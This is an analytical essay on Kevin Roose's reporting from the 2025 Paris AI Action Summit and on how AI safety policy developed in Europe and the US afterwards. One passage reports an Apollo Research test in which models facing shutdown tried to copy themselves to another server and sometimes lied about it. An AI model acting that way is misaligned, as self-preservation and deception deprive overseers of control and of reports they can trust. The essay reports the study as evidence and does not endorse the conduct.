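# Kevin Roose's Reporting on the February 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

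## What Roose reported from Paris

The AI Action Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence (AI) held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. French president Emmanuel Macron and Indian prime minister Narendra Modi co-chaired it. Kevin Roose, then a technology columnist at The New York Times, covered it in a short article, "5 Notes From the Big A.I. Summit in Paris" (February 2025, hereafter "the dispatch"), and on Hard Fork, the podcast he hosted with the journalist Casey Newton. His main claims were that the summit had pushed the dangers of advanced AI aside in favour of growth and national advantage, and that policymakers did not grasp how soon very powerful AI might arrive.

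Roose had been a Times columnist since 2017, after writing a column at New York magazine and making a television documentary series about technology (Roush, 2026, *Tech columnist Roose departing NY Times*). He and Newton pitched Hard Fork in 2021 expecting to cover cryptocurrency. The show began in the autumn of 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI soon became its main subject (Newton, 2026, *What was Hard Fork?*). Roose made news himself in February 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried to break up his marriage during a long conversation. He left the Times in August 2026 to start a company with Newton, Machine Gods Media, whose first product is a programme about AI with the American public broadcaster NPR. He has since become a contributing writer at The Atlantic (Roush, 2026, *Tech columnist Roose joining The Atlantic*) and published *The AGI Chronicles*, a book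 on the race to build superintelligence.

Roose's own position on AI is relevant to reading his dispatch. "We are not doomers," he told Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *Kevin Roose and Casey Newton partner with NPR*. "We are not accelerationists." In AI slang, a doomer thinks advanced AI may well end in catastrophe, and an accelerationist wants AI developed as fast as possible with little regulation. Roose also uses both words in the dispatch to describe other people.

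### The summits before Paris

Paris was the third summit in a series that Britain began. The first, the AI Safety Summit, met at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023 to discuss the risk from the most capable AI systems. Twenty-eight governments signed its closing text, the Bletchley Declaration, according to UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In that update, ministers reported that participants considered misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing.

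The UK meeting was small, with about 150 representatives over the two days by the UK government's count. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives a cap of 100 people, but the host's count is probably safer. The guest list, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), was broad for its length. It included China and the United States, about forty companies and industry bodies, and a similar number of universities, institutes and campaign groups. Mistral, the French AI start-up, and Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, were on the list and also appear in Roose's notes from Paris.

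South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. National leaders met by video on the first day, and digital ministers met in person on the second. The agenda had widened by then, and the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* gives three priorities: safety, innovation and inclusivity. The official list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) shows that 20 governments took part. The UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* records that ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration, and that 16 AI companies made safety commitments alongside it.

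The Paris summit was much larger. CSIS put attendance at more than 1,000 people from more than 100 countries, including several dozen heads of state. Corbet and Madhani (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *World leaders, CEOs and scientists from over 100 countries are meeting*, that US Vice President JD Vance attended on his first foreign trip in office and that China sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists a scientific conference on 6 and 7 February, a weekend of cultural events, and then the two official days, with a forum open to all at the Grand Palais on the 10th and a meeting of heads of state and government on the 11th. There were also more than 100 side events. The five official themes were public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance.

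The summit was deliberately large. CSIS judged that having so many countries there made consensus much harder to reach, but that the large attendance served France's aim of attracting interest and investment in its AI sector. The size also limited how much any one visitor could see. A reporter at Bletchley could at least hope to follow the main discussion, but so much was happening in Paris that Roose could follow only a small part of it.

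### The five notes

Roose wrote the dispatch on the first of the summit's two official days, after the opening session and before the leaders' meeting, the main political event. He refers to opening remarks "on Monday", which was 10 February, as having already happened, and writes that Vance "is expected to appear on Tuesday". He therefore could not have been reacting to Vance's speech or to the final summit statement, which he knew only as a leaked draft.

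Over the previous decade, the European Union had passed strict laws on data privacy and social media, and then the AI Act, a general law on AI systems. In his first note, Roose wrote that Europe now appeared to be having second thoughts. His main example was Macron, who had just announced $112.5 billion of private investment in French AI, championed Mistral and argued against "punitive" regulation. Roose thought it was probably too late to stop the AI Act, which was due to take effect in stages. Several American AI executives told him they still found Europe a harder place to do business than a market like India.

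This note agrees well with other accounts of the same two days. CSIS puts the French investment figure at more than €109 billion over several years. It reports that Macron, in his speech on 10 February, described a European model of AI built on intellectual property, creativity and the protection of children, whereas EU policy since 2020 had rested on fundamental rights, safety and trustworthiness. The day after Roose wrote, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the summit that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs" and announced €50 billion on top of €150 billion that private investors and companies had pledged. The executives' complaint deserves more caution because they have an obvious interest in lighter rules and Roose does not name them.

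In his second note, Roose described the summit's mood. He wrote that the earlier meetings in Britain and South Korea had been "much more focused" on the risks of advanced AI, up to human extinction, but that in Paris "the doomers have been sidelined" in favour of a more optimistic view. He reported that the organisers had invited speakers to talk up medicine and climate science, while most talks about AI taking over were held at unofficial side events. He gave two reasons for this. Macron and his team had decided to stress the positive, and the industry seemed to have noticed that policymakers are more receptive to AI when they do not think it will kill them.

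Roose's third note is about DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up that had released a model that could work through hard problems step by step, reportedly at a fraction of the cost of the leading American models. People in Paris talked about it constantly. Roose thought it mattered because it gave hope to smaller AI companies in Europe and elsewhere that had thought they could no longer compete. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told him DeepSeek had shown that "all countries can be part of A.I."

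Roose's wording here is stronger than his evidence. When he introduces DeepSeek, he says its costs were "reportedly" low, but a paragraph later he says it "proved" that a developer might need only tens of millions of dollars, not hundreds of billions, to keep pace at the frontier. The comparison is also uneven, because tens of millions is a plausible cost for training one model, while hundreds of billions is the scale of a whole industry's building plans. Delangue had an interest in promoting this lesson, since he runs a business that depends on many developers making and sharing models. The note is still useful as a report of what people in Paris were excited about, but not as a source on what DeepSeek spent.

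The fourth note covers the new Trump administration's AI policy, which Roose called the week's most popular guessing game. The administration had repealed President Biden's executive order, which set up a testing programme for powerful models, but had not yet replaced it with a full agenda. Some people at the summit hoped that Elon Musk, who had voiced fears about AI, would persuade the president to be cautious, while others expected accelerationists such as the investor Marc Andreessen to win. Roose did not side with either group, but reported that one AI executive described the administration as "high variance", meaning chaotic. He added that Vance might settle the question on Tuesday.

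Roose ended with what he called his biggest surprise, that policymakers "can't seem to grasp" how soon powerful AI systems could arrive or how disruptive they could be. His benchmark was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as "an A.I. system that matches or exceeds human abilities across many domains". This definition is loose because it doesn't specify how many domains, or whether the human is an average person or an expert. Two people could accept it and still disagree about whether a given system qualifies. Roose contrasted the forecasts of three company heads, who expected AGI within about five years or sooner, with conversations in Paris that he found lacking in urgency. He also acknowledged that the industry's leaders might be "way off" and that new obstacles might appear.

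### What kind of evidence this is

Roose introduced the dispatch as "some of what I'm seeing so far", not as a study of the summit, and counted himself among the "hangers-on". It contains three kinds of material, which do not carry equal weight.

The firmest parts of Roose's reporting are public remarks and documents, because anyone can check them. They include Macron's investment announcement, the opening remarks of Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy to the summit, and a talk that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave at the company's Paris office on Sunday 9 February. Roose also draws on conversations with people in the industry. He names only Delangue; the others are "several American A.I. executives" and the person who used the phrase "high variance". The rest is his own impression of panels and discussions.

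Some of Roose's notes have more evidence behind them than others. He based his claim that doomers were being sidelined on the programme, an official's speech and a leaked draft, although the leaders had yet to meet. He had much less evidence that policymakers were failing to see what was coming. That note names three people, Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, all of whom run AI companies. It names no policymakers and quotes none from interviews. Roose gives two examples of their language, "multi-stakeholder engagement" and "innovation-enabling frameworks", without saying who used them. He may well have been right about the people he listened to, but readers cannot tell how many there were, how senior they were, or whether they spoke differently when no columnist was present.

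### The podcast, and other people's words

The second piece of coverage, Hard Fork's *A.I. Accelerates in Paris + Can A.I. Fix Your Love Life?* (2025), appeared on 14 February, three days after Vance's speech. The episode's reading list includes the Times's news story about the speech. The Paris segment takes up about 21 minutes of the 72-minute episode, and most of the rest is about dating apps. An outline on the podcast site Castbox lists Vance's "America First" agenda and Amodei's concerns among the topics, so the segment included topics that the dispatch came too early to cover.

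The episode's description is blunter than anything in the dispatch. It describes a summit racing towards AGI with "a conspicuous lack of action" on safety. Those are the programme's words and should not be quoted as Roose's. The same goes for the software-generated sentence in Castbox's summary, in which the discussions "shifted from prioritizing AI safety to exploring its opportunities".

Other analysts used stronger terms than Roose did. The Digital Forensic Research Lab, a unit of the Atlantic Council think tank, titled its analysis *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025). Roose does not use the word "competition" in his dispatch. He comes closest in the note on European regulation, where he writes that Macron was wary of falling behind and feared a "less competitive" French tech sector. To explain why the doomers had lost their place, he points to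 optimism as a deliberate policy and to the industry's salesmanship. He never names Bletchley Park, and he covers both earlier summits in a couple of sentences. The claim that Paris traded safety for national advantage is a fair reading of his first three notes together, but he does not say so in any one of them.

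## The claim that the summit turned from safety to competition

Roose claimed that France had given the dangers of advanced AI less of the summit's agenda, that governments had come to care more about growth and keeping up with rivals, and that AI companies had changed what they told governments. The first claim could be true without the second, since a host can rewrite a programme without any other government changing its mind. Roose had better evidence for the claim about the agenda than for the other two.

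### The agenda

As evidence that the agenda had changed, Roose reported that talks about AI takeover had moved to side events, that safety groups had panned a leaked draft of the closing statement, and that Anne Bouverot had attacked "exaggerated fears" in her opening remarks. The draft is more useful evidence than Bouverot's remarks because readers can now compare it with the text that governments adopted.

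Relying on the draft statement did not mislead Roose, because the final version is almost word for word the same. Transformer's *Leaked*, an article in a newsletter on AI policy, printed the whole draft, dated 30 January, in the week before the summit. In the final statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published with a list of signatories, officials filled in the number of countries and spelled out an abbreviation. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a copy from 7 February, also has a sentence about "mapping" existing areas of AI governance and a footnote limiting the statement to civil uses of AI, but neither is in the final statement.

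The table below compares the Paris statement with the Bletchley Declaration, whose text comes from the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

| Subject | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Paris statement, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models | No mention; the word "risks" appears once, about "information integrity" |
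| Loss of control | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | No mention |
| Scientific assessment | Support for an international research network on frontier AI safety | Support for a planned UN scientific panel; no mention of the International AI Safety Report |
| Commitments | Risk-based national policies, safety testing, further summits | A platform for public-interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use, a network of observatories on jobs |

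The texts fully support Roose on catastrophic risk and loss of control. The International AI Safety Report surveys what scientists know about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led its more than one hundred contributors. The first edition came out shortly before the Paris summit, too late for the Bletchley signatories to cite. The Paris signatories could have cited it but did not. According to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, organisers left the report to a side event while company executives took the main stage.

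Paris compares better with Bletchley on commitments. At Bletchley, governments mostly resolved to cooperate and encouraged companies to be open, and they set no deadline except for another meeting in 2024. The Paris signatories at least launched some named bodies. Nick Moës, who runs the AI governance non-profit The Future Society, told Transformer that the energy observatory was an "important step forward", though he also wanted stronger action on systemic risks.

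The Paris summit produced no new commitment about severe dangers. In Seoul, governments had agreed to identify the thresholds at which the risks from advanced models would become severe, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit. The Paris statement contains nothing about thresholds. It commends the two earlier summits and "notes" the voluntary commitments that came out of them. I think this omission is stronger evidence for Roose's claim than any change of tone, because governments had said they would do this specific work.

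The size of the meeting explains some of the statement's vagueness. Jessica Galissaire, one of the experts Euronews (2025) interviewed, said that when so many countries draft a text together they often end up with "a very weak statement, or even platitudes". But size doesn't explain why the word "catastrophic" went missing, since China, the United States and the European Union had all accepted it at Bletchley. The Paris draft already lacked the word before the summit began.

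France had also made its choice well before the summit. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, wrote in July 2024 that France had "deprioritized" the risks of misuse and loss of control in favour of its own vision of AI governance. That was months before DeepSeek released its reasoning model and Trump returned to office. Roose was therefore right to call the change a deliberate decision by Macron's team, and the mood he found in Paris in February can't have been its original cause.

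Bouverot had an argument for the decision. Asked before the summit about AI escaping human control, she said, "There's no evidence of that risk today." Transformer described her as dismissing catastrophic risks in general as "science fiction", but she didn't go that far in that interview. She said there was "a bit of a science fiction moment" around the time of the Bletchley summit, when ChatGPT was still new. Others in Paris felt the same way, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who said in Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape* that governments should "lead with science, not science fiction".

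Even so, "no evidence" was too strong by February 2025. Two months earlier, Apollo Research had put leading models in a test scenario in which they faced shutdown. Some tried to copy themselves to another server, and sometimes lied about it when questioned. The scenario was artificial and the attempts failed, so the experiment did not show that AI could escape control in practice, but it was some evidence on the question Bouverot had been discussing.

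Her better argument was that France was broadening the conversation. One of the five official themes still covered safety. An article from eTrade for all, a UN-backed partnership on digital trade, called the shift from speculative long-term risks to immediate issues "not a step back but a leap forward". Some researchers had similarly complained that talk of extinction at Bletchley drew attention away from problems such as biased algorithms. A summit can reasonably cover more than one kind of harm, but the broader agenda doesn't explain why the final statement, which covered more subjects, didn't mention loss of control.

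### Governments' priorities

Roose's evidence about governments in general was weaker. His main example was Macron's investment drive, but Macron was one leader among dozens, and as host he had the most to gain from presenting France as a good place to build AI. Courting investment also does not prove that a government has stopped worrying about safety. The Bletchley signatories had also endorsed a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation.

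Independent accounts fill some of the gap. DFRLab judged that the summit's attention had shifted "almost exclusively, to competition", and quoted Macron promising that Europe would "simplify" its rules and "resynchronize with the rest of the world". Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) reports that OpenAI executives said government leaders in private meetings were more interested in getting huge data centres built in their countries than in discussing safety. This evidence goes beyond Macron's public speeches, but OpenAI was a potential builder of those data centres, so leaders had an obvious reason to raise the subject with its executives in particular.

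CSIS saw the same shift in the leaders' speeches and noted that Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute within days of the summit. But it also reported that China announced a new body in answer to calls for a Chinese AI safety institute, and that Bengio discussed the risks of the most powerful models at side events. "Almost exclusively" therefore seems too strong a description of what governments cared about, although it fits what most leaders said on stage.

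DeepSeek gave leaders another reason to think about competition, and in the weeks before the summit they had begun to back national AI companies. The hope that others could copy DeepSeek's success depended on the cost being as low as people said. Hassabis, who runs a rival laboratory, called the reported cost misleading, and he had a point. The widely quoted figure of under $6 million covered only the final training run of the model on which DeepSeek built its reasoning system. It was calculated as if DeepSeek had rented the chips for that run, and it left out earlier research and experiments.

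Roose's own figure for keeping pace at the frontier, "tens of millions of dollars," was well above that. Part of his point has held up well, since companies outside the American giants could stay close to the frontier. In late 2026, Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and these trail the strongest American models by some months. But staying some months behind is not quite keeping pace, and it does not show that tens of millions of dollars is enough.

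### The industry's message

Roose gave no example and quoted no executive to support his remark that frightened policymakers are harder to win over. But the remark fits other reporting on what companies were saying at the summit. Axios reported that Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told the audience that "the biggest risk could be missing out". Arthur Mensch of Mistral urged Europeans to adopt the technology faster, and Altman said the summit had a "very different energy" from Bletchley and Seoul.

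CSIS reports that many of the companies that had promised in Seoul to write safety frameworks, which set out how they would test for and manage severe risks, had done so by the Paris summit, but that none of them presented one there. They used the stage to present new products and talk about innovation. I find this more telling than the speeches. So the companies hadn't dropped their safety work, but they had decided that this audience didn't want to hear about it.

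The setting probably encouraged this, since companies tend to sell things at exhibitions. *What happened at the Paris AI Summit*, a set of slides by Knott, a computer scientist from Wellington, New Zealand, describes the summit as "two completely different things": a meeting of government leaders with company bosses and prominent researchers, and a "rather cheesy media event" in a huge exhibition centre.

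Not every executive joined in. Amodei issued a statement calling for "greater focus and urgency" on several topics, including the risks of AI and the economic changes it would bring. But he also wanted democracies to "keep the lead", so even the industry's best-known dissenter combined safety with competition. Roose's explanation of motive remains a guess, because nothing the executives said in Paris shows whether they had calculated that fear was bad for business or were simply following the tone their French hosts had set.

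### Critics who were neither doomers nor optimists

Roose's contrast between doomers and optimists leaves out a third group, who thought the summit had failed for different reasons. Kak and Myers West, who attended as delegates, co-direct the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry's power. They supported France's plan for AI in the public interest, but feared that a "false urgency" about an AI arms race would overshadow it and serve "narrow industry interests". They wrote that companies and governments were setting the terms of this race in closed-door conversations outside the summit.

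They objected that most proposals on jobs involved retraining workers, and argued that workers should have a decisive say in whether employers use AI at all. They thought speakers too often presented AI as a tool for sustainability and ignored the environmental strain of building it. They also worried about the prominence of military AI on the agenda. *In the rush to embrace AI, do not sacrifice human rights*, by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, similarly criticised "uncritical" enthusiasm and a shift towards deregulation.

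A return to the Bletchley summit's agenda would not have satisfied these critics. The Paris programme and final statement covered jobs and the environment, but the critics still thought that a few large companies were getting their way. Their criticism supports Roose's view that commercial interests had gained influence in Paris. It also counts against his account of who had lost out, because the people who feared extinction were not the only ones sidelined.

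### Whether the shift lasted

The Paris summit's change in emphasis mostly lasted through the first year. India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. Bouverot gave a keynote there, and according to Digital Watch's summary, *Building Trusted AI at Scale* (2026), she presented AI as a worldwide transformation open to more than a few nations or corporations. One speech is limited evidence about a whole summit, but access for more countries had also been a central theme of the Paris statement.

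Roose had thought it "probably too late to stop" Europe's AI Act, and he was right. Its first bans took effect on 2 February 2025, a week before the summit, and its rules for general-purpose models followed that August. In February 2025 DFRLab expected the law to be fully in force by late 2026, but that November the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Macron's talk of simplifying the rules had become a formal proposal within nine months, so Roose's sense that Europe was having second thoughts looks well founded.

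Governments began to talk about control again in the autumn of 2026. On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted in its headline that France was not among them. But seven weeks later, Macron hosted his own meeting and warned of "real risks to our collective security". The meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

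This text is much closer to the Bletchley Declaration than to the statement Macron sponsored in 2025. The full version, in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), covers model misalignment and loss of control by name. Developers promise to have ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all sides commit to sharing warnings about serious incidents. The signatories list the earlier efforts they are building on, which include the safety commitments made in Seoul but not the 2025 Paris summit.

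The Paris Call is limited in who signed it and what it requires. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought it was too weak. It sets no shared limits on risk, so the thresholds that governments had hoped to propose by February 2025 were still missing in November 2026. Developers need only support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Stanciuc counted six governments and ten companies as signatories, while the Dutch list has nine of each and includes Britain and Japan. The Dutch list is probably more reliable on governments, because the Dutch government signed the text. On either count, far fewer countries signed than the sixty or so that accepted the vaguer statement in 2025.

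Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further on 30 November, saying that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which systems could build themselves without human control. He said nations should agree that humans must always keep control of these systems. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The compact's proposed guardrails include telling the public about risks and letting independent experts check how developers manage them. The compact is still a proposal, but it puts loss of control, which the Paris statement left out, at the top of a major economy's diplomatic agenda.

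The worry about falling behind has persisted. Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026) reports that in early December, less than a month after the Paris Call, Macron asked for more public and private investment so that Europe could keep up with the United States and China.

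## The American position before and after Vance spoke

When Roose wrote his fourth note, Trump had repealed Biden's order on testing powerful models, and people in Paris were guessing what he would do next. Vance gave them an answer the next day. Some hoped that Musk, who Roose wrote was then one of Trump's top advisers and also ran an AI company, would push Trump toward caution. Others thought Andreessen and like-minded investors would have more influence, and expected Trump to "tear up any regulations that could slow [AI] down". Roose wrote that nobody expected stability any time soon.

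On 23 January 2025, Trump signed a new order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Roose left it out, although he did write that the repeal was only one of "a few moves" so far. The order's title pointed towards deregulation, so even before Vance spoke, the evidence favoured those who expected Andreessen to prevail. Roose was still right that there was no full agenda, because officials did not publish their plan until July.

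### The speech

Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes on 11 February. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he began by saying that he would talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, which he recalled was the name of an earlier summit. He then made four main points. The administration would keep American AI the "gold standard" and make the United States other countries' "partner of choice". It opposed "excessive regulation", which he said could kill the industry just as it was taking off. It would keep American AI free from ideological bias and not let it become a tool for censorship. It would also follow a "pro-worker growth path" in which AI created jobs.

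Vance aimed many of his complaints about regulation at Europe, but he never mentioned the AI Act, the law at the centre of Roose's first note. He said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. He attacked the Digital Services Act, which covers how online platforms deal with illegal and harmful content, and the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, which he said burdened smaller firms with endless legal costs. Both laws are older than ChatGPT, so this part of the speech continued an existing trade dispute as much as it set out a policy on AI.

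Vance also said he was glad to see a "deregulatory flavor" in many of the conversations at the summit. He wanted that shift, so he is not a neutral witness, but his impression matches what Roose had written the day before about Europe's second thoughts.

Vance's most distinctive argument was that the people demanding the most aggressive safety regulation are very often those who already lead the market, and that governments should ask whether such a rule would benefit the public or the incumbent. This suspicion had some basis, since Sam Altman had told a US Senate committee in 2023 that the government should license powerful models, and large companies can obtain a licence more easily than start-ups. But it fits poorly with what companies were saying in Paris, where American executives complained to Roose about European rules and most of the industry's leaders talked about adoption and growth.

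On jobs, Vance said that AI "will never replace human beings" and that industry leaders who talked about replacing workers were missing the point. He promised to include workers in major federal decisions and said schools would teach students to supervise AI tools. He offered no evidence that AI would never replace people, and he contradicted the heads of the companies that he praised America for having.

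Vance used the word "safety" five times, but never about anything specific an AI system might do. The specific threats he described came from "hostile foreign adversaries", who he said had used AI for surveillance, censorship and propaganda. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and to work with allies to stop adversaries from getting capabilities that threatened everyone. He didn't name China, whose vice premier was attending the summit, but he warned against cheap, subsidised technology "from CCTV to 5G equipment".

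Near the end, Vance described holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. He compared AI to such weapons, which he said are dangerous in the wrong hands and tools for liberty in the right ones. He added that this did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters". The comparison explains the rest of the speech quite well, because if the danger of AI depends on who holds it, a government can deal with the danger by making sure its own side is ahead. Vance did not address the loss of control discussed at Bletchley, which could happen no matter who holds the AI.

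The speech matched the expectation that the accelerationists would win, and it contained nothing like the caution that some attendees hoped Musk would bring. Vance even promised a level playing field for "little tech", a term that Andreessen's investment firm had adopted in 2024 for the start-ups it lobbied for. This doesn't prove that Andreessen had persuaded anyone, because Vance had worked in venture capital and may already have held these views. Vance's position still involved some government control over the industry. Keeping chips from adversaries restricts what companies can sell, and a promise that American AI will be free of ideological bias implies some say over what they build.

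### The two refusals

The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement. CSIS counts 61 countries and regional blocs that did. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) notes that China was among them.

The British government said it did not sign the declaration because the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on "harder questions around national security", according to Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*. A spokesperson said Britain agreed with much of the text and had signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit. Asked whether Britain was following Washington, the prime minister's spokesperson said they were "not aware of the US reasons or position".

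The American reasons are harder to establish because Vance did not mention the statement in his speech. John Tasioulas, a philosopher quoted in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment*, looked for them in Vance's wider argument that governments should worry less about safety and more about seizing opportunities. This is a reasonable inference, since a text about inclusion and sustainability, agreed by dozens of governments, had little in common with the international rules Vance wanted, which would foster AI and not "strangle" it.

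Tasioulas doubted the British account and thought Britain refused because of its strategic alignment with the United States and its existing preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. A British government source denied any attempt to curry favour with Washington. The alignment theory is plausible, since the new American administration mattered to Britain on many issues besides AI, but Britain's stated objection also fits its later behaviour. Within days, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute to stress security. The Dutch government also lists Britain among the signatories of the Paris Call of November 2026, which covers loss of control and which the United States did not sign.

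The refusals to sign are poor evidence that both governments had turned against safety, because the Paris statement contained so little on severe risks that someone worried about those risks could also object to it. For example, Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes about AI policy, called the statement disappointing in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* and was glad that neither country had signed.

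### How commentators read the speech

The warmest response came from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a "full-throated rejection" of European precaution and as the end of a one-month correction of what R Street considered Biden's "fundamentally fear-based" policy. R Street also argued that if regulation weakened American and European companies, autocratic governments would fill the gap, and values such as free speech and privacy would suffer along with the economy. It thought Vance had left Europe the option of changing course and working with the United States against those governments.

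R Street was right about how far American policy had moved, but it overstated Vance's influence on the summit's direction by using the word "resets". France had chosen its agenda many months earlier, and officials had drafted the closing statement before he arrived. The article also blames Europe's weakness in technology on regulation without considering other causes, such as a smaller pool of investment capital.

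Wildeford had mixed views on the speech. He agreed that AI could make the future much better, but only if governments understood it in advance. He thought Vance was wrong to treat calls for safety rules as mainly a scheme to benefit big technology companies, because those companies generally oppose regulation and lobby hard against it. He also asked how the administration planned to keep its promise that AI would not replace people. The question is fair, because Vance's speech listed training and education but no policy if he turned out to be wrong.

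The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes weekly reviews of AI news, condemned the whole event in an account titled *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*. His title goes further than Roose's claim that the doomers had been "sidelined". It fits Vance's line that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" better than the French programme, which still had a theme on trust.

### From the Action Plan to testing before release

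The administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio, the three senior officials who signed its introduction, wrote that the AI race was "America's to win". The plan cites Vance's Paris speech in its second footnote. Its three parts cover faster innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. On 23 July Trump also signed orders to promote exports of American AI, speed up permits for data centres and prevent what he called "woke AI" in the federal government. The orders closely match Vance's promises on foreign partners, energy and ideological bias.

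The plan included some safety work. It recommended that federal experts test leading models for national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that the government fund research on understanding and controlling AI systems. But the plan's main aim was to speed up AI development, so it mostly continued the position Vance took in Paris, with more detail on the safety concerns he had said he was not dismissing.

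The larger change came in May 2026, when the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Musk's xAI to test powerful models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the earlier approach. But on 21 May Trump declined to sign an order on the subject and cancelled an Oval Office event with technology executives. PBS quotes him as saying he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" over China.

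He signed a version on 2 June. The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which ones are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. The 30 days are counted back from this earlier release, although some news reports described them as 30 days before public release. The order also rules out any reading that would create a mandatory licence for new models.

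Anthropic's Mythos model was the immediate cause, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026). Anthropic had at first refused to release it publicly because it could expose weaknesses in the computer systems of banks, governments and hospitals. The report called the new regime an "about-face". The decision to examine models before release was a reversal, since Trump had repealed Biden's testing programme less than eighteen months earlier. The reasons for it were less of a reversal, because the order is about cyberattacks and American security, which Vance had also treated as legitimate concerns, and it sets no test for whether a model might escape human control.

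In a much less voluntary action that June, the Commerce Department also ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that users had got past their safeguards. Anthropic had to take both models offline entirely for more than two weeks. Vance had told foreign governments and businesses in Paris that America wanted to be their partner of choice, but sixteen months later the order cut off any of them that relied on those models.

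In August the White House finished the framework for the voluntary reviews but would not publish it, Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported. Sources described parts of it for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not define either term. During the review, companies would limit their own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who used it.

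The secrecy revived Vance's question about incumbents. Officials briefed a handful of companies, and people in the industry told Semafor that others might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Adam Thierer of R Street, which had warmly praised the Paris speech, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime" that looked more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants stronger federal rules, argued in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook". Exempting open models and less advanced systems spares many smaller developers the cost of a review, but it doesn't help a small company that is close to the frontier and cannot find out whether the framework applies to it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September,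 according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a further voluntary agreement. Its terms include internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Trump also backed building more data centres at the signing (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). On 3 December officials and company leaders set the first deadlines under the accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as nonbinding. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, names the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceX. The companies are to hire outside safety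 auditors by 31 December, with January dates for control standards and board reviews.

"High variance" has proved a more accurate description of the administration than either of the expectations in Roose's note. Those who expected deregulation were right about the speech and most of 2025, but they would not have predicted that the president would sign a safety accord with the industry or that the Commerce Department would force a company to withdraw its best models. Those who hoped for caution eventually got some, though the reports attribute it to Mythos's hacking abilities, not to Musk. American policy towards international agreements has changed much less, and the United States stayed out of the Paris Call in November 2026 as it had the Paris statement.

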